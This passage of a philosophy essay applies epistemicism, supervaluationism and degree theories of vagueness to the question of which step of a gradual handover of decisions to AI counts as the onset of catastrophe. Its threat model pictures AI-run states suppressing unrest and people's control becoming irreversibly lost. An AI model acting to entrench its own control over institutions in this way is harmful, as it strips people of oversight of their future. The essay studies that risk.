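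Enough resistance could remove a tipping point. Suppose that each time the benefits office hands another tenth of its rulings to AI, strikes add 15 pounds to the cost of an AI ruling. When that cost falls to 99 pounds, the office hands over the first tenth. An AI ruling then costs 114 pounds and a clerk's ruling costs 110, so the office takes the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues have a partial answer, which is that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that a state with advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it had any effect. Past governments depended on people to work and fight for them, so the history of revolts may be a poor guide to a time when governments no longer do. This answer is more convincing for the later steps of the delegation series than the earlier ones. A strike by clerks would stop the benefits office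 at step 300, when they still make the decisions, but not at step 900. Jedlička accepts that control could still be lost permanently, and that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order.

Reversal makes it harder to speak of a single onset. The country with 200 institutions might reach step 800, revolt, and return to step 300. Decades later it might go through the series again, this time permanently. If a catastrophe requires permanent loss, as Sienicki and Sienicki hold for disempowerment, then no catastrophe had happened when the country first reached step 800. By the time it reaches step 800 again, one may have. There is still at most one onset, but we can no longer tell from the step number alone whether the country has passed the onset.

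If the success of a revolt depends partly on chance, then even with complete knowledge of the country at step 800, we could know only how likely people are to regain control, not whether they will. That probability might fall from 60% to 1% over many steps, and we would have to decide how low it must be before control counts as lost.

### Would a tipping point settle the onset?

A point beyond which people could never regain control would be a strong candidate for the onset. It would mark a real difference between neighbouring steps, unlike the 50% line in the series of 1% losses, and fit definitions that require permanent loss. It might come surprisingly early. In the office with AI at 120 pounds, the dividing line is at 20%, when clerks still decide four cases in five. As the secret lock-in showed, a catastrophe can happen before anyone notices much difference.

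There might also be many such points, since Chin and colleagues note that humanity as a whole has no defined locus of authority. The banks might pass their tipping point at step 500 and the army at step 900. Even if we knew both, we would still not know which of them, if either, was the onset for the country.

The greatest difficulty is defining what counts as irreversible. Scientists who study tipping points also disagree on whether they must be irreversible. Both definitions in IPBES's *tipping point*, a glossary entry from the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, require that the system does not return to its earlier state. Disaster Risk Gateway's *Tipping Point* reproduces a definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in which a system reorganises "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so the change need not be abrupt or irreversible.

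Global Tipping Points counts a change as irreversible if it does not reverse under the conditions that triggered it, or if recovery takes "significantly longer" than the change did. In the model by Park and colleagues, regaining half of all capability takes about four times as long as losing half. Four times as long probably counts as "significantly longer", but it is unclear whether one and a half times would.

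A definition could drop the comparison of times and be based only on whether people could restore the old arrangement. That would depend on how much they were willing to do. Suppose the benefits office has handed over everything and AI costs 120 pounds a ruling. A subsidy of 81 pounds would cut the cost of a clerk's ruling from 200 pounds to 119, and the office would start giving rulings back to its clerks. As the clerks regained their skills, the government could reduce the subsidy and eventually end it. Few people would call the handover irreversible if 81 pounds a ruling could undo it, and nearly everyone would if it took 81 million, but no single extra pound would turn a reversible handover into an irreversible one.

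## Epistemicism: one step is the first catastrophic one, and nobody can know which

According to epistemicism, one extra pound can make the difference between a reversible handover and an irreversible one. If the benefits office's handover counts as reversible with a subsidy of 81 pounds a ruling, but not with one of 81 million pounds, then it stops being reversible at some exact sum in between. On this view "catastrophe" has an exact cutoff too, so one step in the delegation series is the first catastrophic one, and nobody can know which. The best-known defence of epistemicism is the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Vagueness* (1994), which argues that a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap when it loses one particular grain, although we can't tell which.

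In *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, a critical study of epistemicism, Wright (1995) says that epistemicists must give a reason to believe in these exact cutoffs and explain why we can't find them.

### Why there would be an exact onset

Ordinary logic implies that a series that starts safe and ends in catastrophe has a first catastrophic step. One can resist this by denying that every statement is either true or false. After step 150 of the 1% series, the future has lost about 78% of its expected value, which is between the thresholds of 50% and 90% that Greaves considers reasonable. Perhaps "a catastrophe has happened" is neither true nor false at that step.

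Williamson argues that it is incoherent to say that a statement is neither true nor false. His argument needs only two principles, which Domosławski (2022) sets out in a doctoral thesis on epistemicism. A statement that something is the case is true if and only if that thing is the case, and false if and only if it is not. Suppose that "a catastrophe has happened" is neither true nor false at step 150. Because it is not true, the first principle implies that no catastrophe has happened. Because it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that no catastrophe has happened, which is a contradiction.

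Wright replies that a statement can be borderline without lacking a truth value. He thinks two competent people can disagree about a borderline case without either making a mistake, so the case must be compatible with both answers. This avoids the contradiction, because Wright never claims that "a catastrophe has happened" is not true at step 150. But he also has to avoid asserting that every statement is true or false, even though he can't give an exception. Epistemicists can agree that both people judged step 150 with equal care, though they add that one of the two is right.

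Roy Sorensen, another leading epistemicist, argues for exact cutoffs with a story about two identical people who grow from short to tall. We can adapt it to two identical countries, A and B, that go through the 1% series at the same speed, with A one step ahead. It seems that A must reach catastrophe before B. If so, there is a time when a catastrophe has happened in A but not in B. The countries are only one step apart, so a single step must be enough to bring about the catastrophe.

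Wright objects to the assumption that a process which starts earlier must finish earlier. The assumption holds for water evaporating from a bowl, because the process ends exactly when no water is left. But it can fail when the end of a process is vaguer than its beginning. Country A has begun as soon as it takes one step, while "a catastrophe has happened" gives the process no such clear end. Wright would say only that no step is definitely safe if the next is definitely catastrophic, which is compatible with a gradual change. An epistemicist will answer that "definitely" here just means "knowably", so the cutoff still exists but is hidden. Wright sketches another meaning, which he admits is preliminary. On this account, something is definitely true if anyone who judged otherwise must have gone wrong in a way that discredits their judgement, for instance by looking in bad light.

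None of these arguments forces a critic to accept an exact onset, so much depends on how strongly we are attached to classical logic. Williamson thinks classical logic is far better than its rivals in simplicity, power and past success, so we should keep it even if an exact cutoff is hard to believe in. Sorensen agrees, in a passage quoted in Jackman's *Temporal Externalism and Epistemic Theories of Vagueness* (2004): "Beliefs about how language works are far more peripheral than beliefs about logic". He would sooner revise our beliefs about language than our logic.

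### The margin for error

Someone looking at a distant tree can know that it is between 2 and 200 metres tall without knowing its exact height. Williamson's explanation is that we know something only if we could not easily have been wrong about it. Suppose the tree is exactly 20 metres tall and the observer can judge heights only to within a metre. If she believes that it is at least 20 metres tall, she is right, but she would have wrongly believed the same about a tree of 19.5 metres. She can know that a tree is at least 20 metres tall only if it is at least 21 metres tall, which leaves a one-metre margin for error.

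Williamson applies the same idea to vague words. Let $S(n)$ again mean "after step $n$, no catastrophe has happened", and let $K$ mean "someone knows that". With a margin of one step, the principle is

$$K\,S(n)\rightarrow S(n+1).$$

If someone knows that step $n$ is safe, then step $n+1$ is safe too. Let $k$ be the onset, so that $S(k-1)$ is true and $S(k)$ is false. If someone knew that step $k-1$ was safe, step $k$ would be safe too, but it is not. So nobody knows that the last safe step is safe. By the same reasoning in the other direction, nobody knows that the first catastrophic step is catastrophic.

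The margin principle looks like the tolerance premise, but it does not lead to the paradox. We can apply the tolerance premise repeatedly, but the margin principle lets us infer $S(n+1)$ only if we *know* $S(n)$. To apply it again we would have to know $S(n+1)$, and the principle doesn't guarantee that we do.

The margin can be wider than one step. Suppose the onset in the 1% series is step 150 and the margin is five steps. Then steps 145 to 149 are safe and steps 150 to 154 are catastrophic, but nobody can know this about any of them.

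### How a word gets its cutoff

The observer is uncertain about the tree because her eyesight is limited. But even someone with perfect measurements of the 1% series would not know where the onset was, so their ignorance must have another cause.

Williamson traces our ignorance to the word itself. Domosławski compares this to measuring a tree with a yardstick from a careless maker, some of whose sticks are too long or too short. Suppose yours happens to be accurate, and you find that the tree is exactly ten lengths tall. You still don't know that it is ten yards tall, because you might easily have bought a longer stick and concluded that it was nine.

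The meaning of "catastrophe" depends on how people use the word, and they could easily have used it a little differently. If a few more writers had called a moderate loss of influence a catastrophe, the onset might have been step 149 instead of step 150, and nobody would have noticed. So someone who says at step 150 that a catastrophe has happened is right only by luck, because if the onset had been step 151, she would have said the same thing and been wrong.

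We can't remove this luck by studying how people use the word. Nobody has a record of every use or knows the rule by which those uses produce a meaning. Williamson doubts that anyone will ever learn enough about that rule to calculate a cutoff. In the 1% series, where thresholds between 50% and 90% are in dispute, his theory implies that exactly one of the steps from 69 to 230 is the onset and that no further study of society would reveal which.

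The width of this range is a problem for epistemicism. If the onset is step 150 and people can't settle any of the steps from 69 to 229, the margin must be about 80 steps on each side. A small change in usage that could easily have happened would then have to move the cutoff from a loss of 78% to a loss of 50%. That seems a large shift for an ordinary word that millions of people use. It is more plausible for "existential catastrophe", a technical term that relatively few people have used, because a different suggestion in one influential paper might have changed how other people used it.

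A narrower margin would avoid this difficulty, but Wright has an objection to it. With a margin of one step, the principle explains why nobody can know that step 150 is the onset, but not why nobody can know that step 120 *isn't*. Steps 119, 120 and 121 are all safe in this example, so the principle allows us to know that the first two are. A margin of 80 steps would rule out this knowledge, because we could know that step 120 was safe only if step 200 was also safe. An epistemicist therefore needs a wide margin, and has to explain how the word's meaning could easily have been so different.

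Other critics question the link between safety and knowledge. Magidor and Kearns argue in *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety* that people can know something even when a small shift in the meaning of their words would have made them say something false. In *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, Mahtani (2008) finds cases of inexact knowledge where Williamson's argument for a margin fails because the relevant quantity is the same in all the close alternatives. Sorensen makes a different criticism, and Williamson (2007) replies in *Knowledge within the margin for error* that Sorensen has picked the wrong margin principles. If the critics are right, there could still be an exact onset, but epistemicists would need another explanation of why we can't know where it is.

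### If people get used to AI rule

If use fixes meaning, a word's cutoff can move as people change how they use it. Suppose that, by today's usage, the catastrophe begins at step 150. By step 200, people have grown up with AI making most decisions, and they reserve "catastrophe" for famines and wars, so their cutoff might be at step 300. They can then truly say that no catastrophe has happened, even though we can truly say today that one will have happened by step 200, because the word has changed its meaning.

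This doesn't mean that people can prevent a catastrophe by getting used to it. As Wright points out in another context, if "red" meant green, the sentence "grass is red" would be true, but grass would not be red. Similarly, the future would be worth only about 13 units at step 200 whatever people called it. If we ask now when the catastrophe would begin, the meaning of our question depends on how we use "catastrophe" now, while future speakers' usage determines what their own statements mean.

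Williamson's theory requires only that people could easily have used the word differently, not that the cutoff moves over time. Domosławski draws a comparison with "metre", which people once defined by a particular piece of metal. Small changes in how people use the word don't alter the length of a metre, but the people who chose the metal could easily have chosen a slightly longer piece. If "catastrophe" is equally stable, its cutoff could stay at step 150 for a long time while people's attitudes change.

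Even today, different communities use "catastrophe" differently. Newspapers apply it to floods and train crashes, while Forethought reserves "existential catastrophe" for a near-total loss of value. An epistemicist can say that each community's term has its own cutoff, but someone who belongs to several communities may not know which cutoff applies to what she says. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI systems would also produce a growing share of what people read. If that text counts as use, the systems that took over people's decisions would help to determine what counted as a catastrophe.

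Jackman goes further and argues that later usage can help determine what earlier words meant. In 1650, people's use of "gold" did not distinguish gold from platinum. By the time large amounts of platinum turned up in the 18th century, chemists could tell the two apart, so we now say that "gold" did not include platinum even in 1650. Jackman thinks that if miners had found the platinum sooner, people would have treated it as a kind of gold, and we would now say that the word included platinum in 1650. On this view, we can't know the cutoff for "catastrophe" because it depends partly on how people will use the word in the future.

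For gradual disempowerment, this has the unwelcome result that people at step 300 could help to settle that our word "catastrophe" never applied to their situation. Jackman lets even accidental later developments count, so he can't easily exclude a change that comes from people getting used to AI rule. The gold case differs, because the chemists knew more about gold than people did in 1650, whereas people at step 300 might know less than we do about what they have lost. It would be more reasonable to let later speakers refine our word only when they have learned something.

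### How could usage select one step?

Many philosophers reject epistemicism because they can't believe that usage is precise enough to fix an exact cutoff. Jackman asks how our use of "bald" could make someone with 342 hairs averaging 5.0001 millimetres bald, and someone with 342 hairs averaging 5.0002 millimetres not bald. The problem seems even worse for terms deliberately left open. He imagines a court that introduces a term with an incomplete definition so that later judges can refine it. An epistemicist seems committed to saying that the term had an exact cutoff from the first day. "Existential catastrophe" is a similar term, since Ord deliberately left its thresholds vague.

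Epistemicists reply that their rivals have a similar problem. If usage permits any onset from step 69 to step 230 without determining which, it must still be precise enough to include step 69 and exclude step 68. Domosławski argues that this is no easier to believe than that usage determines a single step. This is a fair point against a rival view with an exact range, but it shows only that both views share the difficulty.

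According to lecture notes from NYU, Williamson also suggests that a statement is false by default when usage supports and opposes it equally. If usage at step 150 is evenly balanced for "a catastrophe has happened", that statement is false and the onset comes later. But if usage is also evenly balanced for "people still control their future", the default makes that statement false too, and the two can't both be false if the catastrophe is the loss of that control. An epistemicist would need a reason to apply the default to one and not the other. The notes also raise the possibility that some ties can't be broken, as with the two square roots of −1, $i$ and $-i$. The two roots behave in exactly the same way, so it is hard to see what in mathematicians' usage could make "$i$" the name of one and not the other.

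In *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, Williamson (1996) replies that understanding what we say doesn't always enable us to see whether it is true. So our inability to imagine how usage selects step 150 is not strong evidence that it doesn't. Vann McGee and Brian McLaughlin, whose criticism Domosławski discusses, find this unsatisfying because Williamson doubts that we will ever understand the rules that connect use with meaning, yet relies on the claim that these rules always produce an exact cutoff. Their criticism seems right, in that we have no independent evidence about the rules. The belief that usage selects one step rests almost entirely on the case for classical logic, and it would lose much of its support if another theory could keep that logic without a hidden onset.

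### Does an unknowable onset matter?

An onset that nobody can know about can also seem to have no practical importance. A minister at step 149 who learns that the next step may be the onset has learned nothing about that step's effects. The future will lose about a fifth of a unit, much as it did at the step before.

An epistemicist can accept that the size of the loss doesn't depend on what we call it, and that the onset matters only where people have attached consequences to the word "catastrophe", as in a treaty that takes effect once a catastrophe has happened. But the epistemicist thinks there is a right answer in such cases. If the treaty's parties disagree at step 150 about whether a catastrophe has happened, one side is mistaken, even if nobody can prove it.

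Williams (2011), in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, explains that if borderline cases are a matter of ignorance, as epistemicism holds, we can assign probabilities to them and combine these with our other uncertainties in the usual way. An unknowable onset can then influence a decision just as an unknown fact about the economy can.

### Experiments on borderline cases

Williamson and three colleagues tested whether people treat borderline cases as matters of ignorance by giving questionnaires to Italian students (Bonini, Osherson and colleagues, 1999, *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates*). Alxatib and Pelletier report in *The Psychology of Vagueness* that 652 students took part. One group, the truth-judgers, gave the smallest height that makes it true to say that a man is "tall". A second group, the falsity-judgers, gave the greatest height that makes it false. Other questions covered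 words such as "old" for a person and "long" for a film.

The two groups' answers left a gap. In one study, truth-judgers put the boundary for "tall" at 179.6 centimetres on average, while falsity-judgers put it at 164.1. Bonini and colleagues explain the gap by supposing that people think there is an exact boundary but don't know where it is. On their account, people would rather fail to apply a word than apply it wrongly, so each group avoids the heights it is unsure about. To test this, the researchers asked about boundaries that they took to be exact but unfamiliar to the students, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italians, and found similar gaps. The smallest height that students counted as at least average was 171.5 centimetres, while the greatest they counted as below average was 150.5.

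Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach, in *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, identified an ambiguity in the questions. The instructions asked for the smallest height that makes a man tall, but the students then had to complete a sentence that read roughly "Any man who is at least __ centimetres in height is truly 'tall'". Someone who thinks tallness starts at 170 centimetres can truthfully fill in 180, or even 500. Serchuk and colleagues gave 713 Canadian students either the original questions in English or new versions that asked only for the smallest or greatest value.

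| Study | "Tall": true from | "Tall": false up to | "Old": true from | "Old": false up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonini and colleagues | 179.6 cm | 164.1 cm | 76.6 years | 62.3 years |
| Serchuk and colleagues, original wording | 182.5 cm | 177.3 cm | 58.6 years | 52.3 years |
| Serchuk and colleagues, new wording | 166.9 cm | 173.5 cm | 38.7 years | 43.7 years |

The gaps disappeared with the new wording. The answers for "tall" overlapped, and the difference between the groups for "old" was not statistically significant. But the new questions may have caused other problems. The falsity-judgers' answers for "tall" had a standard deviation of 68 centimetres, so some students must have given heights that make little sense as answers. Serchuk and colleagues don't think such data can support any theory of vagueness, but the results do show that the original gaps depended heavily on the wording.

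Even the original gaps would be weak evidence for epistemicism. Alxatib and Pelletier argue that they fit just as well with theories on which borderline statements are neither true nor false, because each group would then stop at its own end of the borderline range. Bonini and colleagues reject such theories partly because people are not introspectively aware of exact edges to that range, but people are not aware of a single hidden boundary either. Serchuk and colleagues add that students may have understood "average height" loosely, as people do in conversation, so the similar gaps may show only that they treated both expressions as vague.

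Asking for "the smallest height" also presupposes that there is one, which is what epistemicists want to prove. Some of the Canadian students left the answer blank or wrote that the question was absurd. A survey that asked people to name the first catastrophic step in a delegation series would have the same problem. Even if people thought of the onset as a hidden fact, they could be wrong about their own language.

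## Supervaluationism: a range of steps where no answer is settled

Much of the case for epistemicism is that it keeps classical logic. Supervaluationists keep nearly all of that logic without believing in a hidden onset. In the 1% series, Greaves finds thresholds of both 50% and 90% reasonable. Supervaluationists think that people have never settled on one threshold, so at step 150 there is no answer to discover.

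*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine 1975) is the classic statement of this view. It uses a method that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen formalised in 1966. *Theories of Vagueness* (Keefe 2000) defends the view at book length.

### Making "catastrophe" exact in every acceptable way

Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He invents a word, "nice", for numbers. Any number above 15 is nice, and any number below 13 is not. This leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided, and we can't use arithmetic to settle whether they are nice. We could complete the definition by deciding whether each of them is nice, which Fine would call extending the word's meaning. Deciding that 20 was not nice would change the meaning instead.

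Ord's definition of existential catastrophe has a similar gap because he deliberately left its thresholds vague. A precisification is one acceptable way of filling such a gap, and it must not change how clear cases are classified. A threshold of 5% would not be acceptable, because a world government that made the future slightly worse would then count as an existential catastrophe.

Suppose that the acceptable precisifications of "catastrophe" in the 1% series are the thresholds from 50% to 90%. (The range of acceptable thresholds is itself vague, but exact limits make the example easier to follow.) Once we choose a threshold, "a catastrophe has happened" is either true or false at each step. Fine proposes that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. The table shows how this works for three of the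 thresholds.

| Steps | Threshold 50% | Threshold 70% | Threshold 90% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–68 | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Definitely not catastrophic |
| 69–119 | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | Borderline |
| 120–229 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | Borderline |
| 230 onwards | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Definitely catastrophic |

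Fine writes $D$ for "it is definitely the case that". $DA$ is true if $A$ is true on every acceptable precisification, and false otherwise. A borderline claim is one for which neither it nor its negation is definitely true:

$$\neg DA\wedge\neg D\neg A.$$

An epistemicist takes "definitely" to mean something like "knowably", but for a supervaluationist it has nothing to do with knowledge. Someone who knew everything about the country and about how people use the word "catastrophe" would still find step 150 borderline.

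Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, discusses an objection he traces to the philosopher David Sanford, that it may seem odd to study a vague language by looking at exact versions of it. Part of what we know about "small" is that it has borderline cases, and an exact replacement would have none. One reply is that our language is a cluster of exact languages, because we have never settled on one of them in how we speak. Varzi also cites Fine's view that the ways we could make a word more exact are already part of its meaning. For example, someone who understands "existential catastrophe" can see that 70% would be a fair threshold and 5% would not, even if she never wants to choose one.

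### How the theory blocks the sorites

The tolerance premise is false on every precisification. It fails between steps 68 and 69 if the threshold is 50%, between 119 and 120 if it is 70%, and between 229 and 230 if it is 90%. The premise is therefore false, so we no longer have to conclude that step 1,000 is safe.

If the premise is false, some safe step comes immediately before a catastrophic one. Supervaluationism counts this claim as true because it is true on every precisification. But the claim that step 150 is the first catastrophic one is true only for thresholds from about 77.6% to just under 77.9% and false for all others, so it is neither true nor false overall. The same kind of claim is also neither true nor false for every other step from 69 to 230, a range of 162 steps. No step outside that range is the first catastrophic one on any precisification.

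With $S(n)$ again meaning "after step $n$, no catastrophe has happened", supervaluationists accept the first of these claims and reject the second:

$$D\,\exists n\,\bigl(S(n)\wedge\neg S(n+1)\bigr),$$

$$\exists n\,D\bigl(S(n)\wedge\neg S(n+1)\bigr).$$

The first means that there is definitely a last safe step. The second means that some particular step is definitely the last safe one, which would be true if "catastrophe" had an exact cutoff. Fine argues that we can accept that there is a last safe step without treating "catastrophe" as exact.

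Fine also tries to explain why the tolerance premise is so tempting if it is false. Any counterexample seems arbitrary, but he thinks this has nothing to do with vagueness. It seems just as arbitrary that one particular straw should break a camel's back, though we know that some straw will. He adds that the counterexample changes from one precisification to another. Each step makes the difference on only a narrow range of thresholds, so we never find one that clearly does.

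### Connections between borderline claims

Steps 100 and 150 are both borderline. The future has lost 63.4% of its expected value after step 100 and 77.9% after step 150. Although neither step is definitely catastrophic, it is definitely true that if step 100 is catastrophic then step 150 is too, because the loss after step 150 exceeds every threshold that the loss after step 100 exceeds. Fine calls logical relations like this among borderline claims "penumbral connections".

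His own example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both unsettled, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since nothing can be both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is unsettled. Both sentences join two unsettled claims with "and", but only one is false, so we can't work out the status of "A and B" from the statuses of A and B alone.

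The 1% series has the same pattern. "Step 100 is catastrophic and step 150 is not" is false on every threshold. "Step 150 is catastrophic and step 100 is not" is unsettled, because it is true if the threshold is 70% and false if it is 60% or 80%. Fine uses such pairs to argue against theories on which the truth value of a compound sentence is determined by the truth values of its parts, including theories based on degrees of truth.

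Penumbral connections also link different words. Suppose a catastrophe is the same thing as people losing control over their future. Then at step 150, "a catastrophe has happened" and "people still control their future" are both unsettled, but every precisification makes exactly one of them true. Williamson's default rule, by contrast, made both false.

### When the order of steps is unsettled too

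Precisifications of the 1% series place the onset at different steps, but they all rank the steps in the same order from better to worse. When a word has more than one dimension, its precisifications can also rank cases differently. Alxatib and Pelletier give the example of "religion". Belief systems vary in many ways at once, and there may be no way to weigh one kind of difference against another.

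Human influence over society has at least an economic and a political dimension. Imagine two countries, one that hands its economy to AI in 100 steps and then its politics in another 100, and one that does the reverse. Each step removes one percentage point of people's original influence in the domain being handed over. Suppose a catastrophe has happened once people have lost more than 60% of their overall influence. To add up the two kinds of loss, a precisification must also weight each domain.

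| Weight of the economy | Weight of politics | Onset if the economy goes first | Onset if politics goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | Step 86 | Step 143 |
| 50% | 50% | Step 121 | Step 121 |
| 30% | 70% | Step 143 | Step 86 |

If all these weights are acceptable and the countries move at the same speed, there is no answer to which of them reaches catastrophe first. At step 100, people in the first country have lost all their economic influence but none of their political influence, while people in the second have lost all their political influence but none of their economic influence. Some precisifications put only the first country in a catastrophe, and others only the second. Unlike with steps 100 and 150, a catastrophe in either country doesn't imply a catastrophe in the other.

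Some comparisons are still settled. If people in one country have less of both kinds of influence than people in another, the first country is in a catastrophe whenever the second is, whatever weights we choose.

### An existence claim with no instance

The most obvious objection to supervaluationism is that it seems absurd to say there is a first catastrophic step if it is not true of any particular step that it is the first. The same problem arises for "Either a catastrophe has happened at step 150 or it hasn't". Supervaluationists count this sentence as true because it is true on every precisification, even though neither half is true by itself.

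Fine defends this by comparing vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone fishing, and someone says he went to the bank. The sentence is true if "bank" means a riverbank and false if it means a place that keeps money. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings, even though neither half is true on both. Fine calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale". He admits that accepting "A or not A" in borderline cases is counterintuitive, but thinks other considerations outweigh the intuition, above all the need to account for penumbral connections.

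Weatherson's (2003) *Review of "Theories of Vagueness"* reports Keefe's reply to the objection. Keefe distinguishes the truth of an existence claim from the truth of one of its instances, and notes that theories of conversation might explain why we are reluctant to assert the existence claim even though it is true. For example, someone who said that there was a first catastrophic step would lead listeners to expect a fact about which step it was.

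Legal rules can involve the same distinction. A law that requires an election on some day in May does not require it on any particular day. A critic might answer that this comparison depends on the word "requires", which does not appear in the sentence supervaluationists accept, "there is a first catastrophic step". But Fine holds that to assert a sentence is to assert that it is definitely true. On his account, someone who asserts this sentence is saying that there is definitely a first step, without saying of any particular step that it is definitely the first.

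This makes the view consistent, but Weatherson wishes Keefe had said more about phrases such as "sort of nearby", whose vagueness the philosopher Michael Dummett and others think cannot be removed. It is hard to believe in a last centimetre at which something is still sort of nearby, partly because an exact limit would defeat the purpose of the phrase. The objection is weaker for "existential catastrophe". A treaty could set the threshold at 70% and the term would still be useful, so its exact versions are easier to see as ways of completing its meaning.

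### Reasoning with "definitely"

Williamson's argument against statements that are neither true nor false relied on the principle that "a catastrophe has happened" is true if and only if a catastrophe has happened. According to Weatherson, Keefe denies that such principles are always true, and suggests that the usual arguments for them depend on the assumption that every statement is true or false. For example, on the precisification that sets the threshold at 60%, a catastrophe has happened at step 150, but the sentence "a catastrophe has happened" is not true, because truth requires agreement among all the thresholds.

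Keefe keeps something weaker. Whenever a sentence is true, so is the claim that it is true, and the reverse, so we can infer either from the other. For the same reason we can infer "definitely A" from "A". But this inference causes trouble when we combine it with ordinary methods of proof. Consider this argument about step 150:

1. Either a catastrophe has happened or it hasn't.
2. From "a catastrophe has happened", it follows that one definitely has.
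3. From "no catastrophe has happened", it follows that one definitely hasn't.
4. Therefore, either a catastrophe definitely has happened or it definitely hasn't.

Supervaluationists accept the first three lines, but the conclusion is false, since step 150 is borderline. They therefore have to reject proof by cases, which leads from those lines to the conclusion. Alxatib and Pelletier note that two other standard methods, conditional proof and reductio, can also fail. In conditional proof, we assume A, derive B, and conclude "if A then B". In reductio, we assume A, derive a contradiction, and conclude that A is false. A minister who used reductio at step 150 might assume that a catastrophe had happened, infer that it had definitely happened, notice that it had not definitely happened, and conclude that no catastrophe had happened. That conclusion would be unjustified, because it is unsettled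 at step 150 whether a catastrophe has happened.

Keefe proposes replacing these methods with more cautious ones. If B follows from A, her version of conditional proof lets us conclude only "if definitely A, then B". She thinks we accept the ordinary method because we confuse it with this one. Weatherson objects that the cautious methods are too weak to be much use, since they can't even prove "if A then A", which is true on every precisification. A supervaluationist could reasonably keep the ordinary methods for arguments that do not contain "definitely", where Fine shows that exactly the same conclusions follow as in classical logic.

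Varzi prefers to change the definition of a valid argument. Most supervaluationists use a "global" definition, on which an argument is valid if its conclusion is true on all precisifications whenever its premises are true on all precisifications. Varzi defends a "local" definition, on which an argument is valid if, on each precisification, its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. On the precisification that sets the threshold at 60%, "a catastrophe has happened" is true at step 150 but "a catastrophe has definitely happened" is false. The inference from the first to the second is therefore invalid on the local definition, and the argument by cases fails at its second line.

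This seems better than Keefe's solution because it keeps the ordinary methods of proof unchanged. The drawback is that an inference can be invalid even though it never leads from a true premise to an untrue conclusion. But Varzi points out that supervaluationists can still define the global notion of validity and use it when they want to.

### Do people accept "tall and not tall"?

A man of middling height is tall on some precisifications and not tall on others, but he is not both on any of them. Supervaluationists must therefore count "he is tall and not tall" as false. They must also count "he is neither tall nor not tall" as false, because he is one or the other on every precisification.

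Alxatib and Pelletier tested whether people agree. They showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 5′4″ to 6′6″. For each man, the students marked four statements as true, false or "can't tell". Each sheet listed the questions in its own random order. These are the answers for the 5′11″ man, the clearest borderline case.

| Statement | True | False | Can't tell |
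|---|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

The answers to the two simple statements fit supervaluationism fairly well. Two thirds of the students said it was false that the man was not tall, but fewer than half said it was true that he was tall. This makes sense if people can reject a statement without accepting its negation. The small number of "can't tell" answers also fits poorly with the view of Bonini and colleagues that people treat borderline cases as matters of ignorance.

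The other two statements are a problem for supervaluationists, because more students accepted each of them than rejected it. Of the 34 students who accepted "tall and not tall", only one marked both halves, "he is tall" and "he is not tall", as true, while 11 marked both as false.

Ripley (2011), in *Contradictions at the borders*, found a similar pattern with a different word and a finer scale. He showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina a slide with seven pairs, each a circle and a square. In the top pair the circle was as far from the square as the slide allowed, and in the bottom pair they touched. Each student saw one of four sentences and rated it for every pair from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Two of the sentences described the circle as both near the square and not near it. The longer of these repeated the phrase "near the square", while the shorter used "both is and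 isn't", so that the phrase appeared only once. The other two sentences, again one longer and one shorter, used "neither" and "nor".

The average rating was highest for the third pair from the top, at 4.1. That average understates how strongly students agreed, because they disagreed about which pair was the best example. The students' individual highest ratings averaged 5.3, and more than half of the students gave at least one pair a 6 or a 7. Ripley classified 76 students' answers as humps, meaning that their ratings rose towards the middle pairs and then fell. Only 14 students gave every pair a 1, as we would expect from people who thought that contradictions were never true.

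Students agreed with the shorter sentences, which contain "near the square" only once, about as strongly as with the longer ones. This counts against the explanation that people change what they mean by "near" halfway through the sentence, and so aren't accepting a contradiction at all. Ripley thinks a subtler kind of shift, in how people apply a single meaning, could still explain the results. He thinks the best alternative is that borderline contradictions are true, a view he defends elsewhere, but he admits that this makes it puzzling that agreement wasn't higher.

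A supervaluationist would most naturally say that the students made a mistake. Ripley replies that supervaluationists must then explain why so many students made the same mistake about the same cases, and existing accounts don't explain this. Those accounts imply that people will overlook small differences between neighbouring cases, which would produce flat ratings instead of humps. The results are less of a threat to supervaluationism as a recommended way of reasoning with vague words than as a description of how people use them.

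Alxatib and Pelletier try to save more of the theory. They suggest that "tall" can mean either "tall on every precisification" (the strict meaning) or "tall on at least one", and that listeners choose the most informative meaning that makes sense. For "he is tall", they choose the strict meaning. For "he is tall and not tall", the strict meaning would describe nobody, so listeners take the speaker to mean that the man is borderline, tall on some precisifications and not on others. But in the detailed version of this account, "tall" has a different meaning in each half of the sentence, and it is not obvious how that could work for Ripley's shorter sentences, where the vague phrase appears only once.

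Both experiments used simple words for visible things. If people treat "catastrophe" the same way, many would say at step 150 that a catastrophe both has and hasn't happened. On Alxatib and Pelletier's account, that answer would be a sensible way to report a borderline case, though a supervaluationist who took the words literally would have to call the answer false.

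## Degree theories: truer and truer that a catastrophe has happened

Supervaluationists classify both step 70 and step 229 of the 1% series as borderline. Yet nearly every threshold between 50% and 90% implies that no catastrophe has happened by step 70 and that one has happened by step 229. Degree theories record this difference by giving "a catastrophe has happened" a degree of truth, from 0 for plainly false to 1 for plainly true. The sentence becomes truer as the series goes on.

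### Worse is not the same as truer

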